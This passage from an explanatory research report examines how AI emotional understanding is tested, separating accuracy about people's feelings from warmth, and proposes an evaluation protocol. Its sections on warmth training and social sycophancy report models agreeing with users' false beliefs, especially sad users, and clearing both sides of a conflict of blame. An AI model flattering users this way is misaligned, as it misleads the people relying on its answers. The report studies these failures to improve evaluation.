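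These tests reward stereotype accuracy whether the answer key comes from experts, a theory or a majority vote. Experts judge what usually works, a theory describes what usually triggers an emotion, and a majority vote records what most people would expect. The tests can't reward distinctive accuracy because their questions don't describe a real individual whose feelings could differ from the expected ones.

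An answer key can also contain errors that no one can check. Schlegel and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4 to write new versions of all five tests, including the correct answers, and gave the old and new versions to 467 people. On average, people found both equally hard, scoring 62% on the originals and 63% on the new versions. But results varied by test, and on GEMOK-Blends scores fell from 68% on the original to 47% on ChatGPT's version. The new questions may have been harder, or ChatGPT's answers may have been worse, and no one can tell which because the characters are imaginary and can't report what they felt.

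*Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) describes a study in which people judged the plausibility of a model's answers that were marked wrong on the STEU, and found some of them sensible. The paper also objects that the STEU tests only whether someone can name an emotion, not whether they would respond to it helpfully, and that its answers reflect Western ideas about how people should show their feelings.

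Information about the user can be irrelevant on these tests even though it is essential in a conversation. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) gave models stored profiles of different users and tested whether this changed their answers on the STEU. It shouldn't, because the user's background has no bearing on how a character in the test feels. The paper also rewrote questions from the STEM as requests from the user, such as "I'm feeling anxious about my upcoming presentation. What should I do?", and again treated the same answer as correct for every user. This can reveal unfair treatment, but the best advice for a real user may depend on who they are. Someone who stammers may need different help with a presentation from someone who hasn't prepared.

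General knowledge about emotions is still worth testing. A chatbot that couldn't predict that most people feel relieved when an unpleasant boss leaves would misjudge the feelings of many users. A low score is therefore a good reason not to rely on a model for emotional support, although a high score shows only that the model can predict how people generally feel.

### Asking a model about its own feelings

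Other questionnaires ask test-takers to describe themselves. One is the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, which measures how much people share others' feelings. *Heartificial Intelligence* reports that GPT-4o scored 14 on it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 12.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 12. Five of the other models scored 0. Psychology students averaged about 45.

The paper interprets the low scores as evidence that the models lack affective empathy, though it also notes doubts about how well such questionnaires measure affective empathy in people. The problem is more basic for a model because it may have no experiences of being upset, whereas a person who reports being upset by someone else's misfortune can draw on memories of such experiences. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* points out that questions of this kind assume both an inner experience and a stable self.

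A model that has learned to deny having feelings will get a low score, and one told to play a caring nurse could get a high score. Neither score would measure how well the model understands anyone else.

### Leaked questions

Language models learn from internet text, which may include the tests that researchers later give them. A model could then get a question right because it had seen the answer. Psychologists have published full lists of questions for the STEM, the STEU and GEMOK-Blends, and the first two date from 2008.

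*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models for signs of this problem, using four well-known questionnaires about personality, values, morality and antisocial traits. When the most important word in each statement was hidden, the models filled it in correctly 39% of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79% of the time. Some of the correct answers could be good guesses, but the models could also identify what the questionnaires measured and how to score them. When GPT-5 was told to aim for a particular score on each statement, its answers were off by 0.1 points on average.

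None of the four questionnaires tests emotional intelligence, so these results don't show that the models in Schlegel's research had memorized the answers. The scores suggest that leaked answers weren't the main explanation. Copyright restricts the publication of the GECo Regulation questions, yet the models outscored people by 30 percentage points on that test, compared with 18 to 26 points on the three public ones. If the models had memorized the STEU's answers, ChatGPT-4 should have scored well above 72%. Some answers could still have leaked, and the tests also differ in other ways.

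None of these researchers tested models released in 2026. Even the emotional intelligence benchmark that Lv and colleagues published in May 2026 used models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models may well be more accurate, since larger models did better than smaller ones within every family that Shu and colleagues compared. But better scores on the old multiple-choice tests would be weak evidence of that improvement, because each new model has had more opportunities to learn the questions. Models would be much less likely to have already seen new stories and private reports from the people who told them.

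## Studies that measure understanding and warmth together

Models write warmly and usually infer feelings at least as well as people do, but most of the evidence comes from separate tests of each ability. These tests don't show whether a model that infers someone's feelings correctly also makes them feel understood. A few researchers have measured accuracy and warmth together.

### Estimating someone's emotions, then replying

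Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, came closest to testing this directly. Their experiment had three stages:

1. People recruited online recorded a description of a complicated situation in their lives. They rated how strongly they felt happiness, sadness, fear, anger, surprise and disgust, from 1 to 7. The researchers kept 501 descriptions.
2. Other participants read the transcripts, estimated the same six ratings, and wrote replies meant to make the person feel understood. Microsoft's Bing Chat, long since replaced, also estimated the ratings and wrote replies of about the same length.
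3. Each person read one reply, from either a human or Bing Chat. The researchers told some people that a human had written it and others that Bing Chat had, whether or not this was true. The 456 people who finished rated how understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for the reply made them feel.

For each situation, the researchers therefore had the target's report of their emotions, a perceiver's estimate of those emotions, and a measure of how heard the target felt. They posted their data, and *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a set of Korean course notes on statistics, reruns the analysis. A person and Bing Chat both estimated the emotions in 221 of the situations. The table shows how far, on average, their estimates were from the targets' ratings.

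| Emotion | Bing Chat's error | People's error |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Sadness | 1.25 | 1.58 |
| Fear | 1.58 | 1.85 |
| Disgust | 1.16 | 1.43 |
| Surprise | 1.28 | 1.47 |
| Anger | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Average | 1.29 | 1.49 |

Bing Chat was more accurate than strangers on every emotion except anger, where they tied. The difference for surprise could be due to chance, and the difference for happiness barely reached statistical significance. These ratings came from the people who had the feelings, like the storytellers' reports that Oded and colleagues used, so the result is evidence of empathic accuracy. But Bing Chat's lead was only a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale, and the strangers it was compared with were untrained.

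A perceiver can also get a low average error through stereotype accuracy, by knowing how people in difficult situations usually feel. Most people describing such a situation aren't happy, and many are sad or afraid. The course notes list the ratings of the first 16 people in the data. A perceiver who ignored their stories and gave all of them the same profile (happiness 1, sadness 5, fear 5, anger 4, surprise 2, disgust 2) would have been off by 1.48 points on average, about as much as the human perceivers were across all 221 situations. Bing Chat was off by 1.19 for the same 16 people, so its ratings seem to reflect some information from their stories. However, more than half of its advantage over the fixed profile came from one person, who had rated every emotion except happiness at 7.

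Bing Chat did worse when someone's feelings were unusual for their situation. One person who couldn't decide whether to repair a truck or buy another rated their happiness and sadness at 4 and every other emotion at 1. Bing Chat got the sadness right but put happiness at 1 and fear and anger at 3, and its reply described the situation as "very stressful".

### Did accuracy make people feel heard?

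People felt more heard by Bing Chat's replies than by human ones, but less heard when they thought a reply came from Bing Chat. The first two columns of numbers below show these effects in points on a seven-point scale. The last column shows the standardized difference between AI and human replies when both had true labels.

| What people rated | Effect of an AI reply | Effect of an AI label | AI's lead with true labels |
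|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | +0.57 | −0.68 | −0.08 |
| How accurate the reply was | +0.69 | −0.32 | 0.26 |
| Whether the responder understood them | +0.72 | −0.70 | 0.01 |
| Connection to the responder | +0.64 | −0.93 | −0.17 |

In a USC news release (2024), Wakslak says the effects of the reply and the label on feeling heard essentially cancel out. When the replies were labeled truthfully, people felt about equally heard by Bing Chat and by a human. Ovsyannikova and colleagues take this as a sign that people can benefit from AI's empathy even when they know it comes from AI.

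The label affected participants' ratings of accuracy about half as much as their ratings of whether the responder understood them. They may have judged accuracy mainly from the text, and understanding partly from what they believed about the writer. The accuracy questions might therefore be less vulnerable to the label, although the margins of error overlap. But one of these questions asked whether the reply accurately summarized what the person had said, so restating the person's words could raise the score.

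Bing Chat estimated emotions more accurately and also made people feel more heard, but comparing averages doesn't show that the first result explains the second. To test that, researchers would have to check whether people felt more heard when the writer of their reply had estimated their emotions more accurately. The analysis in the course notes doesn't include this test, and the paper's abstract reports the two findings without linking them.

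The notes list both measures for ten people who received a correctly labeled AI reply. Among them, those for whom Bing Chat's estimates were less accurate tended to feel less heard, with a correlation of −0.37. Without the person with the truck, the correlation would be −0.05. Another person, whose partner had been hit by a car, gave the highest possible rating for feeling heard even though Bing Chat's estimates were off by 1.33 points, more than its average error. Ten people are far too few to settle the question, but the full data include more than 200 replies from each source, enough to detect a correlation of about 0.2.

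Warmth could also explain why Bing Chat's replies made people feel heard. In a follow-up study, outside raters gave its replies an average of 5.76 out of 7 for emotional support and the human replies 4.64, a standardized difference of 1.01. Bing Chat's lead in accuracy was much smaller, with standardized differences from 0 to 0.27. The human replies contained more practical suggestions. Bing Chat's wording was also repetitive, with eight of the ten AI replies printed in the notes beginning with some version of "That sounds like a very difficult situation".

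Even so, the raters' scores for emotional support explained only about 3% of the variation in how heard people felt. The amount of practical advice explained almost none, so it isn't clear that the human writers did worse because they gave more of it. People's attitudes to Bing Chat explained about 14%, and mattered mostly when people believed Bing Chat had written the reply, but a good reply may also have improved their opinion of Bing Chat.

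These results are another reason not to rely on proxy raters. The raters saw a large difference in support between AI and human replies, but their scores did little to predict how heard a particular person would feel. It is still unknown whether accuracy would have predicted this better.

### Comparing nine models

Another way to look for a connection is to test whether the models that recognize emotions best also write the best replies. Lv and colleagues did this for nine models from 2025 using FACET (Functional Affective Competence and Empathy Test), a set of 480 items in Chinese and English.

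In 300 of the items, the model chooses an answer and the researchers compare it with a key written by experts. These items cover five skills: recognizing an openly expressed emotion, recognizing a hidden one, predicting how someone will feel, choosing an appropriate way to act, and judging how serious a crisis is. For the questions about emotions, the model chooses from a list of 62. In the remaining items, the model writes a reply to someone with a problem.

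The items about hidden emotions are the most relevant to understanding, because the literal words aren't enough to identify the emotion. In one, Mary catches her husband deleting his messages to an ex-girlfriend. He denies it, and Mary says that since he and his ex are chatting so happily, perhaps she should leave them to it. The correct answer is dissatisfaction or anger.

All nine models did worse on hidden emotions than on openly expressed ones. Their average accuracy fell from 60% to 47% in Chinese and from 51% to 29% in English. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 67% to 58% in Chinese and from 60% to 32% in English. No model scored above 39% on hidden emotions in English.

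This suggests that models have trouble with messages like the promoted user's, which hints at a feeling without naming it. But Lv and colleagues don't report how well people do on the same items, which may be hard for everyone. The characters are also imaginary, so some of the models' answers that were marked wrong may be reasonable. In another item, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without explaining why, and the colleague asks for specific suggestions. Most models said that the colleague felt a sense of grievance, while the experts' answer was aversion or dissatisfaction. The researchers chose the 62 emotions partly for their relevance to Chinese, which may have made the English version harder, although they checked the translations.

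An AI judge compared replies from two models at a time, judging how well they matched the person's tone, showed understanding, helped the person explore their feelings, offered useful ways to cope and sounded natural. The researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, a system used in chess that awards more points for beating a stronger opponent. The table shows each model's average accuracy on the items with an answer key and its overall rating for replies, with its rank in parentheses.

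| Model | Accuracy, Chinese | Replies, Chinese | Accuracy, English | Replies, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.3% (1) | 1088 (3) | 57.4% (1) | 1041 (7) |
| GPT-5 | 63.0% (2) | 825 (9) | 53.8% (2) | 949 (8) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.6% (3) | 994 (7) | 53.4% (3) | 1079 (6) |
| Grok 4 | 57.5% (4) | 975 (8) | 47.1% (5) | 1089 (4) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.9% (5) | 1054 (4) | 44.0% (7) | 1164 (2) |
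| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 54.2% (6) | 1252 (1) | 49.7% (4) | 1080 (5) |
| Kimi K2 | 51.8% (7) | 1214 (2) | 46.9% (6) | 1263 (1) |
| Qwen3-235B | 47.1% (8) | 996 (6) | 39.8% (9) | 891 (9) |
| GLM-4.5 | 46.7% (9) | 997 (5) | 43.7% (8) | 1150 (3) |

GPT-5 ranked second for accuracy in both languages, but its replies ranked last in Chinese and second to last in English. Kimi K2 ranked in the lower half for accuracy, but its replies ranked second in Chinese and first in English. In direct comparisons of the two models' English replies, GPT-5 won fewer than 2% of those that weren't draws.

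A rank correlation shows how closely two rankings agree across all nine models. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, the formula is:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

More accurate models tended to write slightly lower-rated replies, with correlations of −0.30 in Chinese and −0.32 in English.

But nine models are too few to show that this tendency is real. With so few, a correlation has to be about 0.7 or stronger, in either direction, to be clearly distinguishable from zero. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.45. Removing a single model can also change the result substantially. The English correlation would be −0.24 without GPT-5 and −0.88 without Qwen3, which came last in both rankings. The Chinese results come from the same nine models, so they aren't independent confirmation.

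The results count against a strong positive link between accuracy on emotion tests and ratings of replies in this group of models. The most accurate model did not write the highest-rated replies.

### Do the ratings reflect style?

Lv and colleagues interpret their results as a gap between recognizing emotions and using that knowledge in conversation. The ratings may instead reflect the writing styles that the judge rated highly. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also one of the nine models tested. It didn't obviously favor its own replies, which came third in Chinese and seventh in English, and the researchers hid the models' names and swapped the order of the replies. But no person who needed support judged the replies.

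Lv and colleagues tried several AI judges on replies that professional counselors had assessed. They chose Gemini partly because its judgments were stable and it was good at penalizing replies that were "correct but formulaic". The scoring instructions also penalized stock phrases, long lists of advice and formal wording, with a separate penalty for long replies. The researchers then found that models that relied on templates, lists and long answers tended to get lower ratings. This result follows partly from how they chose and instructed the judge, though it may also match what many users want.

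GPT-5's English ratings for the separate skills fit this explanation. It came second of the nine for helping people cope (1474), behind Kimi K2, but last for matching the person's tone (653) and for sounding natural (604). Its low overall rating in English therefore seems to come more from how it wrote than from a general inability to help.

The judge also rewarded replies that picked up on details, so style doesn't explain everything. One user had made a candlelit dinner for her anniversary. Her husband came home late without a gift, although he had recently reminded a colleague about his wife's birthday. Doubao replied, "He can remember a colleague's occasion, yet somehow forgot your most important day." GPT-5 briefly validated her feelings and then offered structured options for talking to him. Doubao's reply recognized why the evening hurt, but the user had already mentioned the birthday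 and said she was deeply hurt, so the reply needed less inference than it might seem to.

The correlation between the two most closely related skills isn't positive either. In English, the rank correlation between recognizing hidden emotions and the rating for showing understanding is −0.25. With nine models, this is again compatible with no relationship or a moderate one in either direction. It's also possible that GPT-5 recognized what people felt but didn't use that information in its replies.

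### From the model's internal activity to its reply

Bollepally and colleagues found that a classifier could identify the emotion in a description more often from the internal activity of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct than from the words alone. They then tested how much of that emotion was still detectable in the model's reply.

The model represents a text as a list of 3,072 numbers at each stage of processing. The researchers took 400 descriptions of situations for each of ten emotions and averaged the model's numbers for each emotion. They subtracted the average for all 4,000 descriptions, which left a pattern showing what was distinctive about, say, fury. Next, they gave the model 200 new messages and measured how closely each message and its reply matched the pattern for the message's emotion:

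drift = similarity of the message to the pattern − similarity of the reply to the pattern

Similarity here is the cosine similarity that Zhu and colleagues used to compare goals. A positive drift means the emotion was weaker in the reply than in the message. The average similarity fell from 0.239 to 0.125, but the drift varied by emotion. It was 0.269 for furious messages, 0.229 for angry ones, close to zero for hopeful ones, and −0.070 for grateful ones, where the emotion was slightly stronger in the reply.

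The researchers also checked which of the ten patterns each text matched best. The best match was the correct emotion for 50.5% of the messages and 36.5% of the replies, compared with 10% for guessing. It was correct for 85% of the replies to grateful people but none of the replies to devastated people.

While writing, the model gave the emotional parts of a message 1.89 times as much attention per token (a word or part of a word) as the other parts. Attention here means how heavily a model weighs each part of a text when it processes another part. The greater attention doesn't show that the emotional parts changed what the model wrote.

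The drift may come from the model using a pleasant tone with everyone, or from it answering anger calmly, as a good listener would. The measurements can't distinguish these explanations, because they track how much a reply resembles an emotion rather than whether it suits the person feeling it. Nobody rated the replies for empathy or accuracy.

The messages were also a problem because each emotion label described a whole situation, but the model received only the first thing the person said about it. The opening message "I spent 5 hours baking a cake yesterday" had the label "furious", and "My car broke down on my way to work yesterday" had the label "grateful". No reader could reliably infer those feelings, so a reply that didn't reflect them might be sensible. The instructions to act as a medical assistant and answer in one or two sentences could also have encouraged a calm tone.

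The experiment covered only one small model, with 20 replies for each emotion. It gives researchers a way to look for understanding that a reply doesn't express, but they would still need to change the internal pattern and see whether the reply changes, which Bollepally and colleagues suggest for future work.

### Making a model warmer

All of this evidence is about models as their developers released them. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, instead gave five models, including GPT-4o, extra training to make their replies warmer and more empathetic. They then compared the original and warmer versions on questions with known answers, covering subjects such as medicine and conspiracy theories.

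The warmer versions' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher. They were also more likely to agree with a false belief the user had stated, especially when the user's message expressed sadness. Their scores on standard tests of general ability didn't fall much, so a developer who checked only those tests could miss the problem. Extra training on a colder style didn't cause a similar rise in errors, which suggests that the warmth was responsible rather than the extra training itself.

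This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of different companies' models, which differ in many ways besides warmth. It shows that making a model sound kinder can make its answers worse, at least with this kind of training. It doesn't show that warmth has to make answers worse, because a developer could train a model to be both warm and correct.

The errors were about facts, though, not about what users felt. A model could correctly recognize that a user is sad and therefore avoid correcting a false belief, which would be a failure of honesty rather than understanding. Warmth training might also make a model worse at reading people, for example by teaching it to apply the same comforting interpretation to everyone, but the experiment didn't test that. Researchers could test it by giving the original and warmer versions personal stories and comparing the feelings each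 version inferred with those the storytellers reported.

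## How to test understanding separately from warmth

Yin and colleagues measured both how accurately Bing Chat estimated people's emotions and how heard its replies made them feel. The table proposes a protocol of six tests that could extend that experiment by combining methods that each have some published precedent.

| Test | What it can show | Published so far | Proposed addition |
|---|---|---|---|
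| Private record | Whether the model knows what someone feels, why, and what they want | Comparing a model's estimates with people's own emotion ratings | Recording causes and wishes, and scoring the reply against the same record |
| Warmth crossed with accuracy | What a rating scale responds to | Making a robot's reactions accurate or inaccurate | Varying warmth and accuracy independently |
| Matching | Whether a reply fits one person better than others with a similar problem | Scoring how much a model's replies vary | Asking readers which message a reply answers |
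| Changed fact | Whether the model notices what a feeling depends on | Switching facts in stories about imaginary people | Using changes that real people say would matter to them |
| Missing fact | Whether the model recognizes what it can't know | Ambiguous factual questions | Emotional messages with and without the key fact |
| Simulated user | Whether the model can discover a hidden feeling in conversation | Several working systems | Checking simulations against real people's private records |

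### A private record of what the person feels

The protocol starts with people who have a real problem or piece of news. Each person does four things:

1. They write the message they would send to a chatbot.
2. They privately rate how strongly they feel each emotion on a list, from 0 to 10.
3. They explain in a sentence what caused their strongest feelings.
4. They say what they want from a reply, such as comfort, advice or just someone to listen.

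People write the message before rating their feelings because someone who has just rated their sadness might mention it in the message, and a model could then copy it. In *The Effect of Emotional Explicitness on Cognitive and Affective Empathy*, Uzun (2026) gave two small open models, OLMo-2 7B and OLMo-3 7B, 24 situations with and without a final sentence such as "I felt really guilty." Sixteen raters scored the replies higher for both understanding and warmth when the message named the feeling, although the models then had less to work out.

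The promoted user's record might show sadness at 7, pride at 5 and fear at 1. She is sad because the promotion would mean giving up work she loves, and she wants help deciding whether to take it. A model that thought she was sad because her friends envied her would be right about the feeling but wrong about the cause, and its advice would probably be useless.

Evaluators also need to record what people want, because outsiders can't always guess it. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) followed people who used a companion chatbot. One participant found some of the chatbot's suggestions reasonable but didn't want to follow them. Another could spare a minute to calm down but might not have time for a walk. A judge who saw only the conversation might have approved of all these suggestions.

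The model sees only the message. It fills in the same form with its best guesses about the person, then writes a reply. It should also reply in a fresh conversation without the form, because filling it in may improve the reply. In *BASIS* (2026), models generally did better at tasks when they explicitly used what they had inferred about someone's mental state. The reply without the form is closer to what an ordinary user would get.

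Scoring the form alone would miss models that understand someone but don't act on that understanding. In *SimpleToM* (2024), Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were over 95% accurate at inferring what characters in a story knew, but only 10% to 24.9% accurate at judging behavior that depended on that knowledge, which is far worse than guessing. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar problem in clinical cases where people correctly identify others' beliefs but fail to use them to predict what others will do.

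The baseline for the emotion ratings is the typical profile from the second section:

improvement = 1 − (model's average error / typical profile's average error)

For the user whose partner had left her, the typical profile was off by 2.67 points per emotion and the personal estimate by 0.83, so the personal estimate's improvement is 0.69. The timid estimate was off by 2.17, so its improvement is 0.19. A model that submits the typical profile gets 0, and one that does worse than the typical profile gets a negative score. Judges can score the cause and the wish on Ickes's scale of 0 to 2 and compare the results with what the model would have scored by always giving the most common answer.

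Judges who can see the private record then score how well the reply fits it. Other raters score the reply's warmth without seeing the record, and the person who wrote the message says how heard they feel.

Published rubrics could help the judges. One in *MindTailor* (2026) caps a reply's score for understanding if it misses a need the person stated or projects unsuitable assumptions onto them, so good wording elsewhere can't make up for the mistake. But judges using this rubric rely on the person's posts, and a private record would be better evidence. The codebook in *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (2026) separates sympathy, such as saying sorry, from naming or exploring what someone feels. Coders agreed reasonably well on both (kappas of 0.78 and 0.66), so people can tell the two apart in a text.

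### Crossing warmth with accuracy

Researchers also need to know what their rating scale responds to. To find out, they can prepare four replies to each message, like the four to the promoted user in the first section, and ask raters to score them for empathy from 1 to 5. Suppose the averages come out like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Right about the person | Wrong about the person | Average |
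|---|---|---|---|
| **Warm** | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.35 |
| **Plain** | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.95 |
| **Average** | 3.8 | 3.5 | |

Warmth moves the rating by 4.35 − 2.95 = 1.4 points, and accuracy moves it by 3.8 − 3.5 = 0.3. This scale therefore mostly measures warmth. We can also calculate how much of the variation among the four averages comes from warmth:

1.4² / (1.4² + 0.3²) = 1.96 / 2.05 = 96%

A warm reply that misreads the person scores 1.1 points higher than a plain reply that understands them correctly. If ratings rise steadily with warmth, a model could make up for misreading every user by increasing its warmth by only about a fifth of the difference between the plain and warm replies.

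These results depend on the replies as well as the scale. Rude plain replies would exaggerate the effect of warmth, as absurd wrong replies would for accuracy. The replies should therefore be about as warm or plain as real chatbot replies, and the wrong ones should contain mistakes that chatbots really make. Researchers also need many different messages, because one message might give an unusual result.

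The right replies might be better written than the wrong ones. Researchers can avoid this problem by pairing people who sent similar messages but had different feelings, such as the promoted user and someone who doubts herself. Each reply then counts as right for one person and wrong for the other, so differences in writing quality cancel out.

If accuracy has a small effect, the raters may not know which reply is right, or they may know but not treat accuracy as part of empathy. To find out which, researchers can show the private records to a second group of raters. If the effect of accuracy rises well above 0.3, the first group lacked information. If it stays near 0.3, researchers need to change the question.

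*Effects of (in)accurate empathy and situational valence on attitudes towards robots* (2010) offers a partial precedent. It showed 133 people videos of a robot whose reactions to someone's situation were accurate, neutral or inaccurate. People trusted the robot less when its reaction didn't match the person's feelings. But when the situation was bad, they rated its empathic ability higher if it reacted as though the situation were good. The cheerful reaction may have seemed friendlier, but the experiment didn't vary warmth separately, so it can't confirm this.

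### Matching a reply to its message

A reply can avoid mistakes by being vague. *EmoHarbor* (Ye, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two people whose presentations have gone badly, a perfectionist who dwells on small flaws and a resilient person frustrated at getting no useful feedback. "Don't be too hard on yourself" sounds kind to both, but the perfectionist might feel that it belittles their sense of responsibility. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that models rely heavily on one template, which makes replies like this a particular risk for them.

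To test for vagueness, researchers can show readers one reply and four messages on the same topic, and ask which message the reply answers. Readers who guess will be right 25% of the time. If they are right 70% of the time, the score after correcting for chance is (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.6. We would expect this score if readers recognized the right message for 60% of the replies and guessed for the rest.

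If only one of the four people mentions a promotion, a reply that repeats the word is easy to match to her message even if it shows no understanding. The messages should therefore share their main facts but contain different clues about what those facts mean to each writer. For example, all four people might have been promoted, but one will miss her old work, one doubts she can do the new job, one will have to manage her friends, and one had hoped to leave the company. Researchers should also hide any phrases that a reply copies from the message.

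Readers' wrong choices can also help show why a reply failed. If readers choose evenly among the four messages, the reply is probably generic. If most of them choose the same wrong message, the reply is specific but fits someone else. A score far below 25% therefore suggests the model misread the person.

### Changing one fact

A model that understands why someone feels a certain way should detect when the reason changes. In *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models*, Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues (2024) tested this with stories in which they could change one fact at a time. In one story, Amy gets into a private college but not the local state college. She is happy if she wanted the private college and disappointed if she wanted the state one. Other versions changed whether she thought she could influence the decision.

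The researchers put 1,280 questions to GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and 567 people. In the stories about goals and control, Claude chose the same emotion as the majority of people 62% of the time, about as often as individual people did (64%).

Gandhi and colleagues counted the majority's choice as correct, so their test rewards stereotype accuracy. They had first worked out the answers from psychological theory. But in another set of stories, about safety and surprise, the theory's answers matched people's choices only 41% of the time, while people agreed with each other 69% of the time. Experts therefore shouldn't decide on their own which facts would change someone's feelings.

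Instead, after completing the private record, each person who wrote a message could change one fact that would make them feel differently, then rate how they imagine they would feel. The promoted user might write that she can keep doing the work she loves, and lower her sadness rating from 7 to 1. She would also change a trivial detail, such as the day she heard the news. People may misjudge how they would feel in a situation they haven't experienced, so this second record is weaker evidence than the first.

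Suppose across 100 messages, a model's inference changes in the right direction 70 times when the important fact changes, and changes 15 times when only the trivial fact changes. The difference of 55 percentage points is a better measure of understanding than 70%, because models give slightly different answers even to the same message.

Researchers can vary two facts at once to see whether a model combines them sensibly. *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025) used dilemmas about a game show, a business deal and a relationship, and tested how the outcome and its fairness together affected the anger models inferred.

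The reply should change too, but changing it doesn't necessarily make it better. *AEQ-Bench* (Luo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gave models recordings of people speaking, along with written descriptions of the context. For example, "Then just give him some money" might refer to a struggling relative or to a political candidate, depending on the context. An AI judge scored how much each model's replies varied, from 1 to 6, and how natural they were, from 1 to 4.

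Qwen-Audio's replies scored highest for variation, averaging 4.86, but only 2.37 for naturalness, because the model often analyzed what people said instead of answering them. GPT-4o's replies scored 4.22 for variation and 3.95 for naturalness, but their variation score was only 2.17 when only the speaker's tone of voice changed, so a text-only test may miss an important weakness.

Another option is to change who tells the story. As *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) explains, a model that tells both people in a conflict that they aren't in the wrong is making inconsistent moral judgments. It could consistently acknowledge both people's feelings, since both may well be hurt, but clearing both of blame suggests that it sides with whoever is writing.

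### Leaving out a fact

Sometimes the right inference is that the message doesn't give enough information. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested whether ten models recognized this in factual questions such as "Who played Annie?", whose answer depends on the version of the film. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, included GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

When the researchers asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models identified 60% to 80% of the 575 ambiguous ones, though they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When the models were only asked to answer the questions, they rarely asked what the user meant. Claude models asked most often, but in only about 5% of cases. Giving models relevant passages from Wikipedia made them even less likely to ask. A model can therefore recognize ambiguity when asked about it, yet fail to ask for clarification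 in ordinary use.

The same could happen with feelings. To test this, researchers would give the model a complete message and an incomplete version that leaves out the fact explaining the feeling. The promotion message is already incomplete, and the complete version would mention that the new job means giving up work she loves. The model passes if it asks about the missing fact, or says what it is unsure of, when the message is incomplete but not when it is complete. If it asks about her reasons in 80 of 100 incomplete messages and 75 of 100 complete ones, it is probably asking out of habit. An opening like "It sounds like..." shouldn't count as uncertainty, because a model can put it before any guess.

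Researchers can measure uncertainty more precisely by asking for a probability. In the promotion example, self-doubt is the right answer for 60 people out of 100. The stated probabilities can be graded with the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, scored 1 if the person doubts herself and 0 if she doesn't.

| What the model says | Brier score |
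|---|---|
| Self-doubt is certain | 0.6 × 0² + 0.4 × 1² = 0.40 |
| Self-doubt is 60% likely | 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 |
| The right answer, after asking each person | 0 |

The first two models have the same best guess and are right about the same 60 people, but the second gets a better score because it expresses uncertainty. The third does best because it responds with a question. Researchers could let the real authors answer a model's questions, then have the model fill in the form again. The drop in its errors would measure how useful its questions were.

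### Simulated users with hidden feelings

Recruiting people for long conversations is slow and expensive, so some researchers use a second AI model to play the user. *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives each simulated user a personality, a backstory, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. For example, a user might be written to want only to vent, or to want help with a moral dilemma without being judged. After each reply, the second model reasons about how the user would feel, updates an emotion score and writes the user's next message. The final score measures how well the model being tested did.

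Across 100 scenarios, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o averaged 79.9 and the August 2024 version averaged 31.8. The researchers repeated the test on ten models, using different AI models to play the user. The rankings were similar, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.94.

The evidence that the emotion scores are realistic is weaker. The scores correlated at 0.82 with those on a short version of Barrett-Lennard's questionnaire, but DeepSeek-V3 both played the user and answered the questionnaire, so the correlation may mainly show that DeepSeek-V3 is consistent.

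Four people also predicted whether the user's mood should rise or fall at 100 points in the conversations. They agreed with the simulation 85.3% of the time and with each other 78.5%. But they had the same information as the simulated user and were predicting the reactions of an imaginary person. Their agreement shows that the reactions were plausible, and stereotype accuracy comes largely from predicting plausible reactions.

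To compare their system with real people, Ye and colleagues asked 50 participants to discuss their own problems with AI models and rate the conversations. This produced 183 usable dialogues, which AI judges then rated. The table shows how closely the ratings of one judge, Qwen3-235B, correlated with the participants' ratings.

| Information the judge had | Empathy | How well replies suited the person |
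|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Conversation and profile of the person | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Conversation, profile and simulated thoughts and feelings | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The simulated thoughts and feelings helped the judge predict whether participants found the replies suitable, but hardly improved its predictions of their empathy ratings. Even the best correlation in the table explains only about a fifth of the variation. Ye and colleagues didn't report whether the simulated feelings matched what participants felt, which a private record could have shown.

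Simulated users may also make a test too easy. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 AI models play customers in the same 165 customer service tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative, gave most of their information at the start and rarely showed frustration. On an index of similarity to the human customers, the best simulation scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers. People asking for emotional support might be even harder to imitate, because they may not know what they feel or may not want to say it.

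Some designs try to make simulated users less cooperative. The simulated users in *EMPA* (2026) differ in the kind of support they need and in how receptive they are, so they don't all open up immediately.

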